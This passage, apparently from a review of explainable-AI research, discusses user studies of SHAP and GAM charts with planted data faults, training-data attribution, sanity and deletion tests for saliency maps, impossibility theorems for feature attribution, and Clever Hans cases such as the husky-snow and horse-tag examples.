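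Twenty-four of the 26 users disliked having no measure of how accurate an explanation was, and one described a constant worry about relying on an incorrect one, but the users kept using the tools. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports similar dissatisfaction among 15 experts from industry and universities who work with text. All of them had used SHAP, LIME or both, but only four said that their methods met their goals. Several also used other methods, often to compare the explanations.

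Developers may also need a different kind of explanation. The six developers in Nguyen and colleagues' interviews traced most faults to the training data, including wrong labels, missing entries and values in the wrong units. A feature attribution shows which columns mattered for a prediction, but not which training examples taught the model to use them. Training-data attribution addresses this second question. In its basic form, it scores a training example z by how much the error on a test case would change if the model had never seen z:

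score of z = L(test case; model trained without z) − L(test case; model trained on everything)

L is the loss on the test case. A positive score means the example helped, because removing it would make the prediction worse. A negative score means the example made the prediction worse, perhaps because its label is wrong. Retraining the model for every example would take too long, so researchers have developed approximations such as influence functions.

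None of the ten people interviewed had heard of training data attribution. In a follow-up study, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024), 31 developers used a mock debugging tool on a misclassified bird photograph and a wrong credit decision. They could choose whether the tool removed, relabelled or gave more weight to training examples, how it measured the effect, and how many examples it displayed. They showed no clear preference for a particular change or measure, and their choice of change depended on what they suspected had caused the error. But they clearly preferred to see ten examples, the maximum, while most research on the method scores one example at a time.

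Only one organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study had deployed influence functions. It wanted to show insurance customers which past drivers had most affected their premiums, but the calculation was slow and kept returning the same highly unusual drivers for every customer.

### Eleven data scientists and six planted problems

Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools to examine a model with known problems. The model used data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant received a printed tutorial and a notebook with the data, the trained model and a set of charts. Six participants, chosen at random, worked with a GAM and its own charts, while the other five worked with boosted trees and SHAP.

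Kaur and colleagues built the session around the six everyday problems from their earlier interviews. They planted four in the data and raised the other two through their questions. Participants got credit for a problem if they expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or a wish to test further.

| Problem | How it appeared in the session | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled-in missing values | The age of 10% of the high earners was replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
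| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns held the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours were cut into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data that change over time | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | A question asked how to improve the model, given 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

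Kaur and colleagues report that participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems each, but the counts in the table add up to 29, or about 2.6 each. Both averages overstate how useful the charts were. The two problems that most participants found depended least on reading a chart, since one question practically named the problem and the other asked for something that 20 cases could not provide. To find the other four, participants had to notice something odd in the charts or the data. They did so 11 of a possible 44 times, even under the lenient scoring.

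Participants were confident even where the fault was hidden. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. Their average confidence fell below 5 only on the question about the 20 wrong predictions, where the difficulty was obvious and most of them correctly recognised that there were too few cases.

### The spike at age 38

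The filled-in ages created a data leak. Everyone whose age Kaur and colleagues had replaced with 38 was a high earner, so an age of exactly 38 became evidence of a high income. The model learned this, and the charts correctly showed a sharp spike at 38. Nothing about real 38-year-olds would explain such a large difference in income from people aged 37 or 39.

Some participants explained the spike away. One using the GAM wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another, using SHAP, ran a statistical test comparing averages in the data, found that it agreed with the chart and concluded that nothing was wrong, with a confidence of 7 out of 7. This agreement was worthless as a check because the test used the same altered ages as the model, so it was bound to show the same pattern.

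The attribution was faithful in this case, because the model did predict higher incomes at 38. The participants mistakenly treated a true description of the model as evidence that the model was sound.

Kaur and colleagues call this kind of overreliance misuse. Most of the 11 participants took the charts at face value and did not use them to investigate further. Two participants largely gave up on a tool that could have helped them, which researchers call disuse. One complained that the GAM charts offered no interpretation. The other could not work out how SHAP calculated its values and came to doubt that it was an interpretability tool.

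The tools' reputation encouraged misuse. Several participants trusted them because they were public and popular, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted they didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed there was a good reason for showing them in log-odds.

Log-odds look simple on a chart but are easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. SHAP scores for boosted trees that predict yes or no are normally in these units. A score of 0.7 therefore roughly doubles the odds of a high income, which raises a probability of 10% to about 18% and one of 50% to about 67%. It is wrong to take 0.7 to mean 70 percentage points, or to assume that bars of equal length always change the probability by the same amount.

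### A survey with rearranged feature names

Eleven people at one company are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are. Kaur and colleagues therefore surveyed a larger group, recruited inside the company and through social media. After removing poor responses, they had 197 participants, all with some experience of machine learning. The survey used the same data, models and tools, but participants saw the results of common commands and could not explore the data themselves.

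About half of the participants saw the real charts. The others saw charts on which Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the feature names, so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared most important and vice versa. The rearranged charts should have made participants suspicious if they judged explanations by their content, but should have made little difference if seeing a professional-looking chart was enough to reassure them.

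Participants who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the charts' content had some effect. But they rated the explanations just as reasonable as the other group did, were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and considered the model just as ready for deployment. Across all the groups, 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% rated it neutral, so about two thirds leaned towards deployment.

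Participants' decisions therefore did not match their beliefs. Most based their deployment ratings on intuition from earlier projects, including whether the performance figures looked good, and some offered to persuade a customer simply by asking the customer to trust their judgement. Others used the charts to build a story. One participant, who saw rearranged SHAP charts, thought that education, a full-time job, marriage and race convincingly explained a high income. Another, who saw real charts, thought it correct that widowed people should earn more, because they inherit. People can build such a story around almost any feature in a table about income, so a plausible story is poor evidence that the model is right.

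The decision was hypothetical and participants lost nothing by approving a bad model, so some might have been more careful at work. The finding that deployment ratings did not differ is also weaker than the finding that confidence fell, because a small difference can go undetected in groups of about 50 people.

With both the real and the rearranged charts, participants using GAM charts answered more questions about the charts correctly than those using SHAP charts, felt more confident in their understanding and found the task less demanding. With the rearranged charts, GAM users were also more sceptical of the model. These results favour glass-box models, but the reason is unclear because the two groups saw different models and differently designed charts. Clearer drawing may account for some of the advantage.

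Neither group understood the charts in any depth. Kaur and colleagues asked participants to describe what the axes represented, and then graded their descriptions of the axis that showed the scores:

| Chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Only repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to one prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| Effect of one feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
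| Ranking of all features | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

Participants who did not understand the scores often mistook them for data labels or the model's predictions. Some participants also expected the tools to do things no tool could, such as automatically checking for social bias.

Participants who felt they understood the charts did, however, tend to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Those with more machine learning experience and those who read the charts more accurately were also less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these last analyses in advance, and experience was only weakly correlated with lower confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27). Experience also did not guarantee that a participant would notice problems. One participant with two months of experience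 worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts.

### A similar test at a bank

*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021) adapted the observed sessions for ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING. Baghele replaced the census table, which many data scientists know from the tools' tutorials, with data on home-equity loans. The label recorded whether a borrower would repay within two years. For 10% of the good borrowers, Baghele replaced the average age of their credit accounts with 78 months, which produced a spike like the one at age 38.

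Nine of the ten noticed it, compared with four of the 11 in the original study. The bank's staff worked with financial data, and they answered an interviewer aloud, which may have encouraged them to mention anything odd. They did no better on the less visible problems. One found the duplicate categories, two the redundant features, one the arbitrary bands and one the outliers that Baghele had added to the list. On average, participants found about two of the problems.

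Baghele saw little misuse but much disuse, a term Baghele also uses for noticing something suspicious and then dropping it. One participant found the jump at 78 months interesting and asked why it happened, but still rated the explanation 7 out of 7 for reasonableness. Another seemed confused by two duplicate columns, then described their effects as if they were different. A third responded well, proposing to remove the borrowers around the spike and refit the model.

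Unlike most of Kaur and colleagues' survey participants, the bank's data scientists did not want to deploy the model, rating their willingness at 2.85 out of 7. They complained about the model's low accuracy, the lack of information about correlated features and the unclear explanations, so the spike alone does not explain their reluctance. Four of them wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the results made sense, but had no chance to do so in a session of about an hour. Baghele notes that learning a dataset and debugging a model normally takes days or weeks. The sessions may therefore show less than a team would eventually find, though they also leave out the deadlines that lead teams to stop looking.

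### Experts and novices with SHAP

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested whether more experience solves these problems, using 12 experts and 11 novices in data science. The participants explored a table of Titanic passengers and a boosted-tree model that predicted who survived. They had a tutorial and several kinds of SHAP charts, and could write their own code. Afterwards they answered ten multiple-choice questions, most of which they could answer from the charts.

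The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, and with so few participants, the gap could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the experts did not clearly outperform the novices. The two groups were about equally confident, with the experts at 6.1 out of 7 and the novices at 5.95.

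Novices went quickly from the data to the SHAP charts and used them as their main guide. They studied the colours and axes, and went back to the charts before answering. They spent 12.1% of the session on the tutorial, compared with 8.7% for the experts. Experts began with the purpose of the data, formed hypotheses about it, and used SHAP to test them. They read one chart of each type closely and skimmed the rest, often checking a point with their own code.

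Novices tended to accept SHAP's explanations as true. One recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely than women to survive the Titanic, when the reverse was true, and used this memory to confirm a single prediction. Experts were more sceptical, but several saw signs in the charts that the model had learned too much from unusual cases and took them as evidence against SHAP. Only two recognised that the problem lay in the data and the model, and that the charts had helped to reveal it. Many experts also stopped consulting the charts once they felt they understood enough, and relied on their first impressions.

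Naqvi and colleagues separated experts from novices largely by their own judgement of each person's experience. They had planned to use a test of AI knowledge, with experts scoring at least 67%, and to adjust the result in rare cases after an interview. But their list of participants shows that seven of the 11 novices scored above 67%, and one expert scored 45%. All the participants were between 21 and 30 years old, and half of the experts had spent less than a year and a half in their jobs. The study therefore compares people early in their careers with others slightly further along, and provides little evidence about engineers with decades of practice.

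Naqvi and colleagues first advertised for participants on public forums and received 400 responses with high scores on the knowledge test. In interviews, most of these respondents turned out to know much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and personal contacts. Online surveys of practitioners now face the same risk, especially when participants are paid and cannot be observed.

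The choice of data also limits how far the results generalize. The Titanic table is a standard teaching example, and most people know that women and children had priority in the lifeboats, so participants could judge many of the charts by common knowledge. A practitioner with a new table of sensor readings or insurance claims would have much less knowledge to judge the charts by.

### Why reading a chart well is not enough

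Reading a chart means stating correctly what it shows, while using it well means drawing a conclusion that the evidence supports and acting sensibly on it. Asked which age contributes most to a prediction of high income, a careful reader sees the spike at 38 and answers correctly. To find the fault, the same person would have to wonder why one year stands out, and then take several steps that don't depend on the chart: count the high earners at each age, find far too many at 38, notice that 38 is also the average age, and ask how someone had filled in the missing values.

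In Kaur and colleagues' study, participants given rearranged charts could read them perfectly and still come away with a false belief about the model. One question asked for the third most important feature according to the tool. A participant with a rearranged chart got the mark for naming whichever feature the chart put third, even though it hardly mattered to the model. Accuracy on such questions was no lower with the rearranged charts.

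For this reason, the scores in Naqvi and colleagues' study do not show which group would be better at debugging. Some of the ten questions went beyond reading and asked participants to reason about wrong predictions or signs of bias. But unlike the studies by Kaur and colleagues and by Baghele, this one did not count how many planted faults each group found. The novices' thorough reading could help a team notice odd cases that others skip, and the experts' habit of questioning the data could help it find the cause. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that mixed teams might combine these strengths, but they observed people working alone.

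An odd chart also doesn't show whether the fault is in the model or the explanation tool. In the survey the fault was in the chart, but participants became less confident in the model and rated the explanation as no less reasonable. Several of the Titanic experts made the opposite mistake and blamed the tool for a fault in the model. To tell the two apart, a practitioner needs evidence from outside the chart. For example, if changing a feature with a large score does not change the model's output at all, the practitioner should check how the tool calculated that score.

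The check also has to be one that a faulty dataset could fail. The participant who confirmed the spike with a test of averages used the same altered ages that the chart was based on. Removing the people with filled-in ages and retraining the model would have been a better test, because the spike would have disappeared.

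## Tests of whether attributions reflect the model

A practitioner who sees an odd chart needs to know whether it describes the model correctly. The correct attributions for a real model aren't known, so researchers test attributions indirectly, by changing the model or its inputs and checking whether the scores respond as faithful ones should.

Even when a model is simple enough to read, which attribution scores are correct depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose one sensor records a machine's temperature plus some electrical interference, and another records only the interference. A model can recover the temperature by subtracting the second reading from the first, even though the second reading has no statistical connection to the temperature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and criticizes SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients for giving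 them importance. The criticism is fair if the user wants to learn about the machine, but for debugging the scores are correct, because a fault in the second sensor would spoil the predictions.

### Randomizing the network

Whatever a neural network has learned is stored in its parameters. An attribution that is meant to help with debugging should therefore change when someone destroys them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

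1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the parameters of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the map is to the original.

Their measures of similarity included SSIM, an index that compares two pictures patch by patch, and the rank correlation between pixel scores. The procedure had 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

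The plain gradient map changed substantially, and so did the map from GradCAM, which combines the patterns detected by the network's last convolutional layer into a coarse heat map. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives sharper pictures. Its map hardly changed, even when every layer was random. The map from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps together, hardly changed either.

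In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network predicts new images no better than chance. Guided Backprop's map of a handwritten zero changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the prediction.

If a map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it cannot show what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the network relied on the bird, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

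With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the correlation stayed high when the comparison ignored the signs of the scores. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop for Integrated Gradients after randomizing only the last layer. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, or by their distance from a baseline, so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are. The scores do depend on the trained network, but a viewer who looks only at which pixels are bright could easily miss the difference.

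### Objections to the randomization test

A map can also stay the same for a random network because the task is too easy. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight it. A map for a random network may highlight it too, because nothing else is there. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks where they knew which part of the image the trained network had to use. In one task, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

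Guided Backprop's output therefore depends at least partly on the model. This helps little when someone is inspecting ordinary photographs, because the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a different problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*: random noise gets an almost perfect score. Two unrelated noise maps have nothing in common, so the test records a large change. A method with noisy maps, such as the plain gradient, therefore scores better even if the noise has nothing to do with the model.

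Binder and colleagues also showed that randomizing a network from the top layer down leaves much of its behaviour intact. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. A faithful attribution map should therefore stay partly the same, leaving the lake blank before and after randomization. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, the outputs remained correlated with the original ones after a layer was randomized. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backprop clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The randomization test ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order.

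Neither critique disputes that an explanation of a model must depend on the model. A method is unsuitable for debugging if its map stays the same on a task where the correct map should change. Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, because noise also passes, and a larger change in the map does not mean the method is better.

The test remains in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it and later variants among the standard measures of fidelity. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomized ten arbitrarily
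 selected layers and scored each method by 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the maps from before and after randomization. A method that produced pure noise would score close to 1, the maximum.

### Deleting and inserting features

Another family of tests changes the input and leaves the model alone. If an attribution has found the features that matter, removing them should quickly change the prediction. *RISE* (2018) proposed two scores based on this idea. For the deletion score, the tester ranks the features from the highest attribution to the lowest, replaces them one after another with an uninformative value, and records the model's output after each step:

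deletion score = (1/n) Σ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), for k = 1 to n

Here n is the number of features (or groups of pixels), and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input with the top k features replaced. A low score is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion score starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a high score is good. Neither test requires knowing the correct attribution.

The tester does have to choose the replacement value, and this choice can decide which method wins. In the toy loan model, the applicant's predicted risk is 0.37. SHAP ranks the loan term first, while the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients all give missed payments the higher score once signs are included. The deletion scores are:

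| Replacement value | Loan term deleted first (SHAP) | Missed payments deleted first (gradient methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| Zero | 0.46 | 0.325 |

SHAP wins narrowly when the test replaces feature values with the average applicant's, and the gradient methods win clearly when it replaces them with zeros. Each wins when the test makes the same comparison as the method. SHAP's scores, for example, also compare the applicant with the average.

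*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for linear models, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients get the best possible deletion score when the tester sets deleted inputs to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get it when the tester adds uniform random noise to them instead. The paper also tested more than 15 attribution methods on a large image network and found that their deletion ranking changed markedly with the replacement.

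Insertion rankings were much more stable, but only because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike anything in the training data. An insertion test starts with a blank or scrambled picture, and a method scores well if the first few pixels it restores make the picture look normal to the network. Picard and colleagues found that most replacements did not completely remove the evidence, since the network still predicted a class with high confidence when the whole image consisted of the replacement. Replacements that removed more information also made the images less realistic.

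Other results suggest caution about judging methods by these scores. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), which proposes a rival to SHAP, reports a worse average insertion score for SHAP than for a random ranking. The test replaced missing feature values with random numbers from a normal distribution, so the result may partly reflect a mismatch between those numbers and the background data that SHAP uses. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight variants of Shapley values, the variants that concentrated their scores on few features tended to do better on insertion, while those that were stable under small changes to the input did better on deletion. Neither score predicted how clear the fraud analysts found an explanation or how confident it made them.

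Researchers have also begun to design attributions to score well. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes attributions directly for the insertion and deletion curves and measures success by the insertion score minus the deletion score. A good score is not independent evidence of faithfulness when the method was built to produce it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that the scores depend only on the network's outputs and do not constrain its internal computation. A high insertion score shows that the chosen pixels are enough to produce the prediction, but the network may process the reduced image differently from the original.

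### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much unfamiliar inputs distort deletion tests. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, so most of the drop must have come from the first network's unfamiliarity with such pictures.

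Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the attribution found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. They repeated the training five times for each condition and compared the methods with a random ranking. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than the random ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared clearly beat it. Both combine the maps from several noisy copies of an image; VarGrad takes their variance, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares.

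Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the test then measures a different network from the one the attribution described, and the new network can learn from features that the old one ignored. In the earlier example of a model that uses only x₁ although x₂ is an exact copy, a model retrained without x₁ loses no accuracy, so an attribution that correctly credits x₁ alone appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and recommend removing features in several steps, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last of a redundant group is gone.

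The shape of the removed area can also reveal an image's class. If an attribution picks out exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognize. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that this leakage strongly affects the results. It proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to make the hole harder to detect. ROAD needs no retraining and reduces computation by up to 99%. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this way of filling gaps depends on the properties of images, so it does not work for tabular data.

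Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that both tests favour blurry maps. Blurring a finished map uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD. This is probably because blurring a map makes the tests remove pixels in solid blocks, which destroys more of an object than removing scattered ones. When Song and colleagues removed half the pixels of bird photographs at random, without using a model to choose them, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle.

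ROAR therefore mainly measures how much information about the label is lost when the features a map ranks highest are removed. This is useful for finding the informative parts of a dataset, but it is poor evidence about a faulty model, which may rely on less informative features.

### What a single set of scores cannot establish

A practitioner who sees a positive score for income may conclude that a higher income would raise the model's output. A score of zero seems to show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither conclusion follows in general for any attribution method with two properties:

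- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline data.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, as in a GAM, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires that the model class include piecewise linear functions, which moderately sized neural networks can represent, and that some of the baseline data lie outside the range of values the user is asking about.

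A model with one feature is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the feature is income on a scale on which half the baseline applicants are at 0 and half are at 10, and the applicant is at 5. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score as the applicant's output minus the average output at 0 and 10. Three models could behave as follows, with straight lines between the points:

| Model | Output at 0 and 10 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 | Score of income |
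|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Near the applicant, a higher income raises the output of A and lowers the output of B, yet income has a score of 0.2 in both models. Models A and C behave identically for incomes between 4 and 6, but their scores for income differ. Any local behaviour can be combined with any score by changing the outputs far from the applicant. Linearity extends the construction to models with more inputs, because a feature that alone determines the output keeps the score it would have in a one-feature model.

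Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on tests. Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides whether the model is increasing or decreasing in a feature. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly in the two cases, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip, which has a probability of 0.5 in both cases, already reaches this limit.

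The guarantee concerns the worst case, and attribution scores might work better on the networks people train than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether the scores could show which way a feature moved the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they do not show how well scores for larger patches would work.

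The theorem does not rule out several uses of attributions. In a linear model, the scores show how the output responds to each feature. The plain gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change, because it does not depend on distant baseline data. SHAP scores are still a valid way to divide the difference between a prediction and the average among the features, as long as the user does not read them as forecasts of what a change would do. The theorem also covers only conclusions drawn from the scores of a single input. A chart of SHAP scores for many people contains more information and can still reveal a pattern, such as the spike at age 38 in Kaur and colleagues' study.

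### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs to learn how its output would change. To find out whether a loan model treats whole-year terms differently, a practitioner can submit the same application with every term from 55 to 65 months. If the model has learned the pattern in the SBA data, the predictions will dip at 60 months. An application with an altered term may be unrealistic, but the prediction still shows how the model behaves, which is what the practitioner is investigating.

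They also calculated how many queries such a search needs. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε when one feature moves by up to δ, and the model's output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature. With n randomly chosen values, the probability of detecting the effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the search never raises a false alarm. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries already give a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a probability of over 90%. This is affordable for a fast model, but a search over all the pixels of a photograph would not be. The user also has to suspect something specific before running any queries, and an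 attribution can help to suggest what to test.

### Theorems about complex models and correlated features

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examined whether an explanation adds anything to what the user already knows, since one that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but useless. They start with the set of models that the user considers possible and that make the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, where a set's complexity is how well its models can fit random labels.

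By this standard, SHAP scores are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is some decision tree, but informative if the user also knows that the tree is shallow. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because a tiny ripple can give the gradient any value at one point. It becomes informative if the user knows that the function has no steep slopes or sharp bends.

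Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of complex models provide no tangible information unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This is a strong interpretation of a theorem about very broad classes of models, including many that ordinary training would not produce. A practitioner who built the model usually knows more about it than that it belongs to such a class. An outside auditor may know much less and has another reason for caution, because a developer can build a model so that its attributions mislead.

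Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. Their example is a credit model with two closely related features, income and the ratio of debt to income. Depending on the random seed, training can produce equally accurate models that rely more on one or the other. Any fixed ranking that places one feature above the other must therefore be wrong for some of these models.

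In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings of this kind. Neural networks show a similar effect. *Signal or noise* compared heat maps for heart recordings across networks that differed only in their random seed. All the networks were accurate, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. The average is a better basis than a single ranking for conclusions about the data, such as Wang and Cheng's advice on loan terms. It is less suitable for debugging a model already in use. If that model relies on income and most of its retrained versions rely on the debt ratio, the model's own ranking is faithful to it, and the average would hide the feature the practitioner needs to check.

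## Whether the tools expose faulty models

A faithful explanation does not help with debugging if nobody notices the fault it reveals, and a partly unfaithful one may still lead someone to the fault. Researchers have therefore also tested the tools on debugging itself, by showing people explanations of a faulty model and asking whether they would use the model. The best-known cases are encouraging, but they differ in how much anyone knew about the fault beforehand.

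### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

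| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no control group. The two mistakes already suggested that the model was relying on snow, so some students might have realized this by looking at the same pictures again without the explanations. Every student also saw a faulty model, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would also have reduced their trust in a sound one.

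Another of their experiments did include a better model. The classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, partly by words such as "Posting", scored 94.0% on its test posts but only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words. It scored lower on the posts (88.6%) and higher on the websites (69.0%). Online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two side by side, and most picked the second version, although the first had higher test accuracy. In a further experiment, workers deleted irrelevant words from the explanations of the worse classifier over three rounds of retraining. Each group of three workers, one per round, took just under 11 minutes in total, and their deletions clearly improved accuracy on the websites.

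In all three experiments, the fault was easy to recognise once displayed, unlike the leaked loan term in the SBA data, which looks like a sensible feature to consider.

### A source tag on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault that nobody had planted. The researchers examined a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models recognised horses with high accuracy. The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the output score.

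The neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of the photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction of "horse" weakened greatly and the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

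The edits prove the fault regardless of how faithful the heat map was, and they turn out to be necessary. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks. The AUC of the first group of networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label, which shows that they had learned to rely on it.

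Clark and colleagues then measured how much importance five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, gave to the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this importance, and whether the watermark had predicted the label during training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector and highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks.

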